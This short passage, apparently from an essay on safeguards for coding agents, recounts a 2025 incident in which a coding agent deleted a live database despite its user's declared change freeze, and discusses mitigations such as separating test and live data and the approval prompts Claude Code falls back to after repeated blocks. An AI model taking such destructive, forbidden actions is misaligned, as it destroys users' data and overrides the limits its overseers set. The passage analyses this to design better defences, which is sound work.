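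Even 0.8 a month is almost ten a year, which is far too many if the company can't restore the data, so most of the safety must come from the last requirement. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database although its user had declared a freeze on changes. The company that made the agent responded by separating test data from live data, making recovery easier and adding a planning-only mode, all of which work whether or not anyone reads the prompt.

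Claude Code instead falls back to approval prompts after repeated blocks. Users may read these prompts more carefully than usual, but Anthropic did not measure this in its experiment. Until the company has tested its engineers on such prompts, it should make the agent stop working on the live database instead.
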